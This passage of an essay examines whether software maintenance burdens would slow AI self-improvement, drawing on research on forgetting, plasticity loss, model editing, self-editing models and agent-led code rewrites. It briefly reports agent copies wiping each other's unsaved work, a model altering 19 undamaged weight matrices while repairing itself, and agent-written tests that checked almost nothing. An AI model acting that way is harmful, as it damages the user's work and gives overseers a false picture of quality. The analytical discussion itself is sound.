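2dγ²σ − σ² = σ(2dγ² − σ)

Suppose 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 changes the error by 5 × (2 − 5) = −15, which is an improvement. Learning a feature of strength 1 changes it by 1 × (2 − 1) = +1, so that feature makes the network less able to withstand the noise. The network learns the strong features first, so more training helps at first and then starts to hurt.

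This resembles entrenchment in the museum's program, where every useful function that assumed one-day tickets made that assumption harder to change. There is little evidence of it in large models, though. Springer and colleagues found no such harm in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion training tokens.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning, whether or not it remembers its old tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses.

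The networks did worse over time, even though the tasks did not get harder. They classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear network, a much simpler kind that can't learn complicated patterns.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five new classes of image at a time and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the old network did better, as the commenter on Hanson's post would have predicted. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

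These networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights (not counting those that represent individual tokens). The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

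At first, more training usually helped the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model started to get slower, the smallest ones after a single cycle and one with 83 million weights after seven. The fitted formula for when this starts is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models will also lose plasticity eventually, but the second of these predictions concerns a model more than twenty times as large as any they tested.

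The onset is also the point at which the model learns Vietnamese fastest, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For the model with 27 million weights, the formula puts the onset at about 90 billion tokens, but the model did not become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle until about 320 billion. The changes were also small. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by just over 1.5% before it started to decline.

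Three of the models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The researchers found no single explanation for the loss. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but a smaller model lost more plasticity without a steady rise in inactive units.

### Thousands of edits to stored facts

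Developers can also change particular facts in a model without retraining it. In model editing, the closest equivalent to patching a program, they calculate a small change to a few weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a museum has moved to another city.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) reports the effects of 1,000 successive edits on five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five fell to roughly chance level on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. An editing method called MEMIT reduced the model Mistral to 24%, but another model, Qwen, still scored 61% after the same treatment. (The experimenters had reduced one of MEMIT's settings below its published value, which may have made it do more harm.)

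In all of these runs, the edits got a perfect score on the test of whether they had worked, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would not notice that the model had stopped working. Naur's group B had a similar problem, since a patch can do exactly what its programmer wanted while ruining the program around it.

*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the damage to noise that each edit adds to the matrix, gradually moving it away from its original state. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in each matrix, and repeated edits disrupt them. They report that their editing method, which protects those directions, preserved much more of the models' general ability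 in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

Other recent methods also do well. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that older methods badly degraded models over 4,000 edits, while its own method largely preserved their abilities. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested editors that give the same result as making all the edits in one batch. Models kept their general understanding of language after 10,000 of these edits, whereas some other protective methods could still fail after several thousand.

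The people who invent a method may choose tests that suit it. Even so, the result for batch-equivalent editing suggests that much of the damage comes from making each edit without properly accounting for earlier ones, and that the number of changed facts matters less. That fits Parnas's view that changes harm a program when the people who make them don't understand its design.

### Models that change their own weights

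In most of these experiments, people controlled the training or editing. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model, SEAL, that generates its own updates. As updates accumulated, its performance on earlier tasks declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and the decline would probably be smaller with it.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit their own weights directly, without the usual training procedure. A model with 27 billion weights could read its weights, run tests on itself and write code to change them. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer of its answers ran past the length limit. Under the same rules, a model with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

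Fan and colleagues emphasise that the large model's accuracy only rose over eight sessions, but their experiment can't show whether a model's edits to itself become harder or more harmful as they build up. Each session started from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the one before, so the final model contained only one edit.

In a second task, the researchers filled part of one matrix with noise, and the damaged copy then solved none of the problems. The large model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it wrongly concluded that the damage was spread across many layers and did the same to 19 undamaged matrices. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied the model's repair to the faulty matrix alone, the copy solved 55%. The unnecessary changes seem to have lowered the score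 by 22 percentage points, although the whole repair altered only 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices.

### Which likenesses go deeper than the outcome?

Forgetting and editing damage share a mechanism with software decay. Many abilities rely on the same weights, just as many functions in a program may assume that ticket prices are whole numbers, so a change meant to improve one can harm the others. Developers who test only the new ability will miss this harm. Information hiding limits the problem in a program, but ordinary training does little to keep a network's abilities in separate weights.

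A neural network's weights are only partly like a program. Naur thought programs decay when the people who understand them leave. Weights can't decay in this way, because training them never depended on anyone understanding them.

Loss of plasticity resembles law II only in its outcome. Lehman's programs become harder to change because there is more to understand. In the networks that Dohare and colleagues studied, many units had become inactive or similar to each other, so the networks had arguably become simpler. More careful edits would not solve this problem, but restoring some variety among the units might. This conclusion is less certain for language models, because nobody has established why they lose plasticity.

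### The cost of upkeep

The known remedies are a kind of anti-regressive work, since they preserve abilities or the capacity to learn without adding new skills. The most common is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. However, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) points out that developers may no longer have the old data.

A model can instead generate its own practice questions and answers. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on these reduced the losses on held-out tasks while preserving the gains on new tasks. It also warns that an average can hide forgetting, because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others.

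Replay takes computing time, and the amount needed could grow. Suppose each new task takes 100 units of training and each old task needs 5 units of replay to keep it fresh. The second task needs 5 units of replay, but the twenty-first needs 100, so half the training is upkeep. In Belady and Lehman's terms, k has risen from 0.05 to 1. If old tasks overlap enough for a fixed sample to protect them all, k stays constant. The experiments described here don't show which case is closer to the truth.

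Some upkeep is much cheaper. *A Deafening Silence* found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights for producing tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Part of the cause is Adam, a common training procedure, which changes each weight by

learning rate × m/(√v + ε)

Here m is the recent average push on the weight from the data, √v is the typical size of that push, and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v turns even a faint push into a large step. If m, √v and ε are all 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by half the learning rate. If ε is 10⁻⁶ instead, the weight moves by about 1% of the learning rate.

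Raising ε for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings (training was unstable in the eighth), without reducing new learning. The largest model had 12 billion weights. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so this upkeep can't be left until training is over.

Dohare and colleagues counter loss of plasticity by resetting units that contribute little to the network's output. Each reset unit gets new random input weights, and its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, resetting about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 training steps eliminated plasticity loss. This supports the commenter's view that the learning method was at fault. It is still unknown whether resetting works as well in large language models.

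Keeping the weights small also helped, but it can interfere with learning. A simulated robot ant whose weights stayed very small could not settle into a good way of walking. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a finding by Han and colleagues that, in language models, stronger pressure towards small weights improved plasticity but made pre-training less effective. Springer and colleagues found a similar trade-off in fine-tuning, where limiting how far the weights could move reduced forgetting but could also reduce learning.

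Developers can also go back to an earlier saved copy. With OLMo-1B, fine-tuning the 2.3-trillion-token copy gave a better result than fine-tuning the later one. Going back loses whatever the later training taught, and the developer has to repeat that training if the model turns out to need it.

### Starting again with new weights

According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on both the old and new data. They wrote in 2024 that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

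The size of this burden depends on how fast the data grows. If a developer adds the same amount of data every year and retrains once a year, the tenth model spends 90% of its training on data that the ninth had already seen. If the data doubles every year, the share is always 50%. Not all of this repeated training is upkeep, because the new network may be larger or better designed and learn more from the same data.

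A model trained from scratch does not carry over edits or inactive units from the previous model, so developers who train every model this way avoid accumulating damage in the weights from one model to the next.

Developers who train a new model from scratch usually still keep the data and the training recipe, and faults can build up there. Suppose a museum's ticket counter broke in 2019 and recorded far too few visitors, so a programmer set the training software to ignore any day with fewer than 50. The museum repaired the counter, but nobody removed the rule. Every model since then has started with new weights, but the rule has kept real quiet days out of its training. If developers also use the old model to help write the new one's training data, some of its mistakes can carry over too.

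The remedies also add to the recipe. A replay mixture, a special value of ε and a schedule for resetting units are settings chosen for a particular model and data set, and somebody has to check whether they still suit the next one. This is part of the hidden debt in training software that Sculley and colleagues described, and new weights do not reduce it.

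## Could an AI escape the burden by maintaining or rewriting itself better?

Developers routinely discard a model's weights and train new ones. They have seldom rewritten large programs from scratch, because doing so by hand takes months or years, but AI agents can now do it in days. An AI maintainer would also differ from Lehman's programmers in its memory, its ability to copy itself and how it spends its time, and each difference weakens some of his laws more than others.

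### Copies, rollback and staff turnover

When a human team doubles, the newcomers have to learn the program, but an AI that has already studied the program could run a second copy of itself. This weakens law IV, because the rate of work can rise with the available computing time, and law V, because the copy already knows the program.

Copies of an AI can still interfere with each other's work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Two minutes into the main run, copies began setting aside, restoring and wiping unsaved work in files that other copies were using. He banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate sets of files.

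Identical copies may also share blind spots. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes another large rewrite by agents, in which models from different companies reviewed each other's work because one often caught what another had missed.

Rollback weakens law II, but only for damage that somebody notices. Mindstone saved its test files before agents edited them and restored them automatically if the tests broke. A patch that passes every test but ignores the program's design would not trigger a restore. Rollback doesn't help with entrenchment either, because undoing entrenchment means giving up useful features.

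An AI can stay on a project indefinitely, which should keep familiarity high in Belady and Lehman's equation and so weaken laws II and V. Today's agents mostly lack this advantage, since they forget each session and developers keep replacing the models. People compensate by writing things down for them. *I cut my agent's instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* (2026) describes a file that grew from 136 lines to 465 between March and August, as each incident added a rule, its story, an example and a rationale. Most of that text was unnecessary, as the title indicates, so the agent's substitute for memory also needed maintenance.

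### Working memory and automatic proofs

Complexity matters because a maintainer must understand the affected parts of a program before changing it, so a larger working memory directly weakens the effect of law II. How much it helps depends on how the parts interact. If each part interacts with only five others, a fixed memory may be enough for a program of any size. If the maintainer has to check every pair of parts, doubling its memory lets the program grow by only about 41%, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of parts.

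Reading code also costs money, however large the model's memory. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source code of Tesseract, a program that recognises text in images, is 2.1 million tokens long, and a list of the dependencies between its parts is 88,000. At $3 per million tokens, reading all the code once costs $6.30 and reading the list costs 26 cents. A model that can take in a long text may still use it badly. Mindstone found that its models couldn't reliably keep all the code and all the tests in view.

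A machine-checked proof establishes that code has some property for every possible input. Compilers for some languages already prove limited properties. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. The Rust compiler rejects code that could do this, except in blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe", which contain about 4% of Bun's Rust code. No future change can bring these bugs back in the rest of the code. Proofs like this lower the chance, estimated by Brooks, that a fix introduces a new defect.

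The compiler does not check that a program does what people want. In one place, the translated code did necessary work inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so it compiled and worked during development but failed for users. A more ambitious proof could have caught this, but only if somebody had first specified the right behaviour. Specifications also go out of date. A proof that the museum's ticket prices are always whole numbers of pounds is no help once the museum wants to charge £9.50. So although proofs weaken law II, they do little about law VII.

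### Laws III to V without an organisation

Lehman justified laws III, IV and V mostly by how companies work. Those laws would apply much less to an AI that maintained itself without a company, although other limits could produce weaker versions of them.

Under law III, the process of change regulates itself, for example when managers respond to falling quality by moving staff from new features to repairs. An AI with a fixed computing budget would face the same trade-off whenever failures forced it to stop and make repairs. But it could respond within minutes, so there is little reason to expect the smooth, multi-year trends that Lehman found in slow-moving companies.

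The only limit left from law IV is the supply of computing time, which may be nearly constant over a month but can grow a lot over several years.

Law V might still hold because the people who supervise the AI need time to absorb what it has done. Sumner chose a nearly line-by-line translation of Bun partly so that his team could still maintain it. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that the capacity of human reviewers limited how many of an agent's changes Meta could accept, and calls the backlog a "wall of diffs". A company could remove this limit by dropping human review, but it would lose the protection that review provides.

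### Can agents refactor well?

Refactoring is often dull and easy to put off, so an agent that did it with little effort would weaken law II. Edwards-Alexander's informal test, in *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), measured the benefit. AI agents had written an application of about 150,000 lines, in which one 17,155-line file handled all database access. Claude refactored that file in 15 steps. After each step, a fresh agent made one change to the code, the same each time, and Edwards-Alexander then discarded it.

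| Stage | Total lines | Lines in largest file | Input tokens for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
| After step 7 | 16,474 | 15,670 | 151,850 |
| After step 14 | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 |
| After step 15 | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 |

The total amount of code hardly changed. The 83% saving came from better organisation, which let the agent find the few files it needed and ignore the rest. The agent still wrote about as much new code as before.

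Each later change would cost about 40 cents less. Edwards-Alexander did not record how many tokens the refactoring used, but the upper limit was five million. If it used that many, and all tokens are treated alike, the savings would cover its cost after about 38 similar changes. The token counts are approximate, and the file was in unusually bad condition.

This test compared versions with different structures, not versions of different ages as a test of law II would, so it doesn't show how quickly a program deteriorates.

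Although refactoring can save this much, the agents let the file grow to 17,155 lines. One likely reason is that developers judge agents on the current task, and a session ends long before any refactoring pays off. That can't be the whole explanation, because this application's development process included an explicit refactoring step, which never led Claude to improve the file. Edwards-Alexander concluded that Claude could not work out which refactorings suited the code without a person's guidance. Claude also carried out refactorings with scripts that often got the indentation wrong, and at first it skipped the most valuable step. An agent adding one feature may also read too little of a program to notice that the same pattern appears in sixty other places.

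Meta's system, RACER, uses ordinary software tools to search the company's code for unused functions, outdated calls and high cyclomatic complexity, and ranks the results by risk. A coding agent then follows one of more than 500 written procedures, and a human reviews the agent's work.

Mockus and colleagues compared how much later maintenance effort changed for files that RACER had improved and for files that people had improved. For example, if effort fell from 10 hours to 7 for RACER's files and from 10 to 8 for the human files, RACER's advantage would be one hour. They found that RACER's improvements reduced later effort at least as much as people's did. This is the best evidence so far that agents can do useful anti-regressive work. But the study covers a limited set of tasks, and most of the researchers were evaluating their own employer's system. The comparison could also mislead if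 RACER tended to choose files that were about to need less work anyway.

They cite earlier reports that this kind of upkeep takes 4% to 14% of development effort, so the direct saving would be modest even if agents did all of it for free. Any larger benefit would have to come from agents doing more upkeep than people do now, and thereby making later changes easier.

### Replacing a program instead of repairing it

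Under Lehman's original first law, people keep changing a program until they judge it cheaper to replace it. Treude argues that coding agents could make replacement routine. In what he calls regeneration, agents write a new implementation from requirements, tests, design constraints and operating records that outlast the old code. An agent might do this every time the requirements change, discarding the previous version's patches and shortcuts.

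Writing code faster shortens only part of the work of replacing a program. Suppose the museum's old program takes 30 hours a year more to maintain than a fresh one would. Writing a replacement takes 200 hours, and checking it and moving the data across takes another 100, so the replacement needs ten years to save the time spent on it. If an agent cuts the writing a hundredfold, to 2 hours, but the other work still takes 100, the whole job takes about a third as long, and the replacement saves that time in 3.4 years.

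Treude worries mainly about knowledge that exists only in the old code, such as the payment service's undocumented retry safeguard. The programmer Chad Fowler is more optimistic. In *The Deletion Test*, he argues that people are afraid to delete code because they don't know what behaviour they need or how to recognise a correct replacement. If they recorded those things, they could delete the code safely. This is sensible advice, but it can't recover a safeguard that everybody has forgotten. And if Naur was right, some of what programmers know can't be written down.

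Human teams have often failed at rewrites for similar reasons. According to Willison (2026), the team usually finds that nobody fully understands the old system, which keeps changing during the rewrite because the business depends on it. The company often ends up running both systems. He recommends adding tests to the old system and refactoring it selectively. Agents greatly reduce the problem of the old system changing, because a rewrite that takes two weeks leaves much less time for changes, but they help less with the lack of understanding.

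### What the published replacements show

The closest published example of regeneration is an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, which Treude summarises. Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library, and Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions, public interface and tests. All three versions passed all 37 tests. The records were 805 lines long, 3.4 times the length of the module, and 453 of those lines were test code.

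The ratio overstates the extra burden, because a well-kept module needs tests and documentation anyway. The ratio might also be lower for larger programs. But the experiment covered only one small module, and all three versions had to satisfy the same tests, so it can't show whether the records would stay accurate through years of new requirements.

The translation of Bun was far larger. Claude translated 535,496 lines from a language called Zig into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

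Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. It still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Willison noted in mid-July 2026 that the new version was still available only as a preview, so more faults may have appeared since.

The agents translated the old code rather than regenerating it from records. They could see it throughout and kept its design, so an undocumented safeguard would probably have survived, along with most of the technical debt. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he may not be an impartial judge.

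Bun also runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Willison inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Claude has therefore rewritten much of the software that its own harness runs on, although a person directed the work.

Mindstone's rewrite did change the design. Mindstone's old backend was 86 small services that had grown over six years to about 500,000 lines, and nobody on the current team had written them. Agents replaced them in about two weeks with a single program of about 231,000 lines in another language.

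The old services had no tests, so the agents wrote them. Because Mindstone had asked for high coverage, the share of code that the tests run, the first tests ran a lot of code but checked almost nothing. Mindstone deleted them and built a system to fail any test that didn't account for everything the service did, including each message it sent and each record it changed. The agents then wrote about 7,500 tests and ran them on both the old and new versions.

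Mindstone reports that no behaviour got worse when it switched over, but the tests can support that claim only for the cases they cover, and the only published account is the company's own. The agents deliberately reproduced the old system's bugs because any difference counted as an error. That method works for a single replacement with unchanged behaviour. In Treude's scenario, a new feature prompts the replacement, and comparison with the old system can't establish how that feature should behave.

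A more systematic test had much worse results. Sas and colleagues had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries. It always received a statement of the library's purpose, the names the tests relied on, and 30% of the tests. In some runs it also received requirements and a description of the design, which another model had recovered from the old code's structure and project files. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without these documents and 35.8% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the documents, though, it divided the code into modules more as the original developers had.

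The agent's own limits were probably a bigger obstacle than the documents. It used a fairly small model, ran out of steps in 69% of its attempts, and passed only about half of the tests it could see. A stronger agent might do much better. But repeated attempts at the same library, with the same kind of documents, typically differed by about 12 percentage points in the share of hidden tests passed. If regeneration were routine, every replacement would risk working less well than the version before it.

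### Does the complexity move into the records?

Regenerating a program can remove outdated assumptions as well as bad patches. If a hundred functions assume that every museum ticket is for one day, an agent that rewrites all of them can drop the assumption everywhere at once. But the museum may have three hundred tests that make the same assumption, and an agent that regenerates the program from those tests will put it back. Somebody has to find and change the tests first, and tests and specifications can become entangled just as code can.

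Treude quotes a writer named Servile, who warns that sufficiently precise specifications "start looking suspiciously like code". If so, law II would apply to the specifications, and the maintenance burden would move to them without shrinking. A specification can still be simpler than the program that implements it. The museum can state its refund policy in one sentence, while the code must also handle failed card payments and lost connections. How much this reduces maintenance depends on how many of those details an agent can safely decide for itself.

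Some developers already treat a harness this way. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison describes Attractor, a coding agent that the company StrongDM released as three specification files with no code. Users give the files to their own agent, which writes the software. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) proposes a similar approach to outside libraries, in which agents replace a library with local code that does only what the project needs. The project then no longer depends on the library's developers, but it also stops receiving their fixes.

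### Do skill and burden rise together?

A programmer who becomes more skilled can maintain the museum's program with less effort, because the programmer's improvement doesn't change the program. A self-improving AI is both the programmer and the program, so each improvement may make it larger and harder to understand. Its maintenance burden could then rise along with its skill, leaving it no better off.

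The strength of this reply depends on where the improvement comes from. It looks weak for the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with several versions of Claude Code, including one without the usual file-editing tools and one that was a year old. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks with each version. A year of harness development made almost no difference to this score, so a more capable model may manage with a simpler harness. Users might still want the features added during that year.

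The reply is also fairly weak when applied to weights that the AI changes by training. For the purposes of law II, a model with ten times as many weights is no harder to train, because nobody has to understand the weights first. That would change if an AI edited its weights by working out what they do.

The reply is strongest for the software used to train AI models. Developers often make a model more capable by adding data sources, training stages and tests, and a change to one can alter the effects of the others. More capable models also produce more code to maintain. But they are better at finding faults and simplifying old code, so the overall maintenance burden could rise or fall.

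A developer could measure whether skill is growing faster than the maintenance burden by having each new model make a comparable change to the software that trained it, then recording how much computing time the change took and how often it broke something. If both fell from one model to the next, skill would be growing faster.

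## How much could maintenance slow self-improvement?

Many people expect AI's self-improvement to slow down, but maintenance is rarely their main reason. Their best-known argument, the "complexity brake", is mostly about discoveries getting harder to make. People who expect acceleration point to how fast AI is improving, but that doesn't show how much effort goes into maintenance. Simple growth models can at least show how large the maintenance burden would have to be, and how fast it would have to rise, to slow self-improvement much.

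### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves proposed the complexity brake in 2011 in reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to speed up its own progress until superhuman AI arrived by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought human-level AI would require people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He doubted that they would understand it in time because, as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

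Allen's argument is about discoveries getting harder to make, not about maintenance. A neuroscientist with a harder problem this year doesn't have to spend more time keeping last year's findings in working order. The two difficulties also have different remedies, since refactoring makes code easier to change but doesn't make ideas easier to find. Since Allen wrote, AI developers have made a lot of progress without understanding the brain in detail, so his example is less convincing now, even if his general point still holds.

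The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied the idea to language models in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building the next models. But he thinks self-improvement would run away only if models kept improving themselves, each improvement were bigger than the last, and the process lost no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

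Little of this friction is maintenance, and some of it concerns judgement. An agent can improve a single measure, such as a model's error on test text, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training (the stages of training that come after general text) is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without harming the model's other abilities. Only protecting those other abilities is maintenance, and it is the same problem as catastrophic forgetting.

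Coordination adds friction. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can think of useful work for 300 every day, and copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert also expects people to keep deciding who gets money and computing time. These limits would slow self-improvement even if the AI's code never needed maintenance.

He illustrates the coordination problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

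overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose maintenance is 30% of a laboratory's work, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. By this law, the laboratory then works only 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7, times as fast, and it could never exceed 3.3 times its original speed however fast the other work became. If AI makes maintenance ten times faster too, the laboratory works ten times as fast. How much maintenance slows self-improvement therefore depends largely on whether AI is as good at maintenance as it is at other work.

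### The case for acceleration

Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly because researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and only rarely through sudden insights. It also says Claude is good at this kind of work. If that is right, much of AI research already consists of repairs that AI can speed up. Anthropic concludes that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person could direct far more work.

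Claude may also be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude then compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the choice of the best model of November 2025 higher 51% of the time, and that of the best model of April 2026 higher 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' choices higher only about 20% of the time.

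In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

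Anthropic admits that its upward curves could flatten, but thinks this unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. Lambert replies that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). The curves have not flattened yet, which is good evidence that nothing slowing progress has so far outweighed the forces driving it. But it is much weaker evidence about what happens next, because a maintenance burden could rise for some time while growing budgets and better models offset its effects.

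### If upkeep takes a fixed share

The models below are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose an AI's capability C would grow exponentially at rate g if all effort went into improvement, but upkeep takes a constant share u. Then

dC/dt = (1 − u)gC

If maintenance takes a constant share u of the AI's effort, growth is still exponential, but each doubling takes 1/(1 − u) times as long. At u = 0.3, roughly the burden suggested by spending figures from the late 1970s, the doubling time rises by about 43%. An AI that would have doubled in capability every 12 months would instead double about every 17 months, and after five years it would be about 11 times as capable instead of 32 times.

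If maintenance takes a constant share of resources, even a very large one, it slows growth without stopping it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, cites a result called the "RSI Tax", in which checking the results took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost. Some of that checking establishes whether a new ability works at all, which isn't quite maintenance. But if upkeep took a constant 90%, capability would still grow exponentially, though each doubling would take ten times as long as it would with no upkeep.

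The picture changes if k, the upkeep that each unit of progress requires, rises with capability. If k is proportional to capability, so that k = k₀C, then

dC/dt = gC/(1 + k₀C)

Once k₀C is much larger than 1, growth approaches a constant g/k₀, which is a straight line. The AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table compares how long an AI takes to become 21 times as capable if it would double every year without upkeep:

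| Upkeep | Burden at the start | Burden at the end | Years taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 4.4 |
| Constant share | 30% | 30% | 6.3 |
| k proportional to capability | 30% | 90% | 16.8 |

Maintenance could therefore produce the linear progress that Lambert expects, but only if k keeps rising as the AI improves, and nobody has measured whether it does. A hard ceiling on progress would require more than a rising k. In Belady and Lehman's model, a program stopped growing because its upkeep rose with its size while the workforce stayed the same.

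### If effort grows with the program

Turski's model divides effort by the square of a program's size, and he kept the effort constant. Suppose effort instead grows as the power m of the size S. Then, for some constant c,

dS/dt = cS^m/S² = cS^(m − 2)

Growth is linear at m = 2, exponential at m = 3, and faster than exponential above 3. The next table shows how many releases each doubling takes for a program that starts with 100 modules and initially grows by 10 modules per release.

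| m | Effort when the size doubles | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unchanged | 23.3 | 187 | 1,493 |
| 2 | 4 times | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 16 times | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

With m = 4, the program becomes infinitely large after ten releases, so the model no longer describes anything real by then.

Exponential growth here requires effort to rise eightfold whenever the program doubles, but much of that increase comes from Turski's assumption about the effort needed for each addition, which is probably too pessimistic for some programs. Linux grew roughly with the square of time in the 1990s. Under that assumption, this would require m = 2.5, so effort would have had to grow about 316-fold while the kernel grew tenfold. It is more likely that drivers took less effort to add than the model assumes. If adding a module takes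 the same effort at any program size, exponential growth only requires effort to grow in proportion to the program.

A larger program isn't necessarily more capable, however. The agents in SlopCodeBench wrote long, repetitive programs that failed more and more tests, and Qwen Code's harness became more expensive to run without solving more tasks. An AI could also become more capable while its harness shrank. Turski's model helps show how growing effort competes with a growing maintenance burden, but its curves don't predict how intelligent a system will become.

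Under different assumptions, a maintenance burden can delay self-improvement, limit it to linear growth, cap it, or barely matter. The outcome depends on whether the burden grows faster than the skill and computing time available to deal with it.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. They asked how much faster researchers would find new improvements if AI algorithms were 1% more efficient, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. If the answer is less than 1%, growth slows over time. If it is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself.

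They estimate the strength of this feedback by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They take this to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raises research productivity.
3. How much better algorithms raise that score, which they put at about 6.5.

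For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really produce four times as much with AI now, and AI gave them no benefit then, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but is probably getting stronger. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Progress could still be fast below 15%, since companies keep adding computing power and staff.

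The paper discusses shortages of labour, data and computing power, but has no term for maintenance. It isn't hard to see where one would go. A constant burden lowers useful research effort by the same percentage at every level of capability, so it leaves the 9% unchanged. A rising one does not. Suppose that, over those 16 points, the share of effort going into upkeep rose from 30% to 50%, and that the fourfold gain in output included upkeep. Effort on new capability then rose by only 4 × 0.5/0.7, or 2.9 times, which is about 7% per point. (The two shares are invented.)

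Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. Improvements amplify each other when R is greater than 1, where

R = χa/σ

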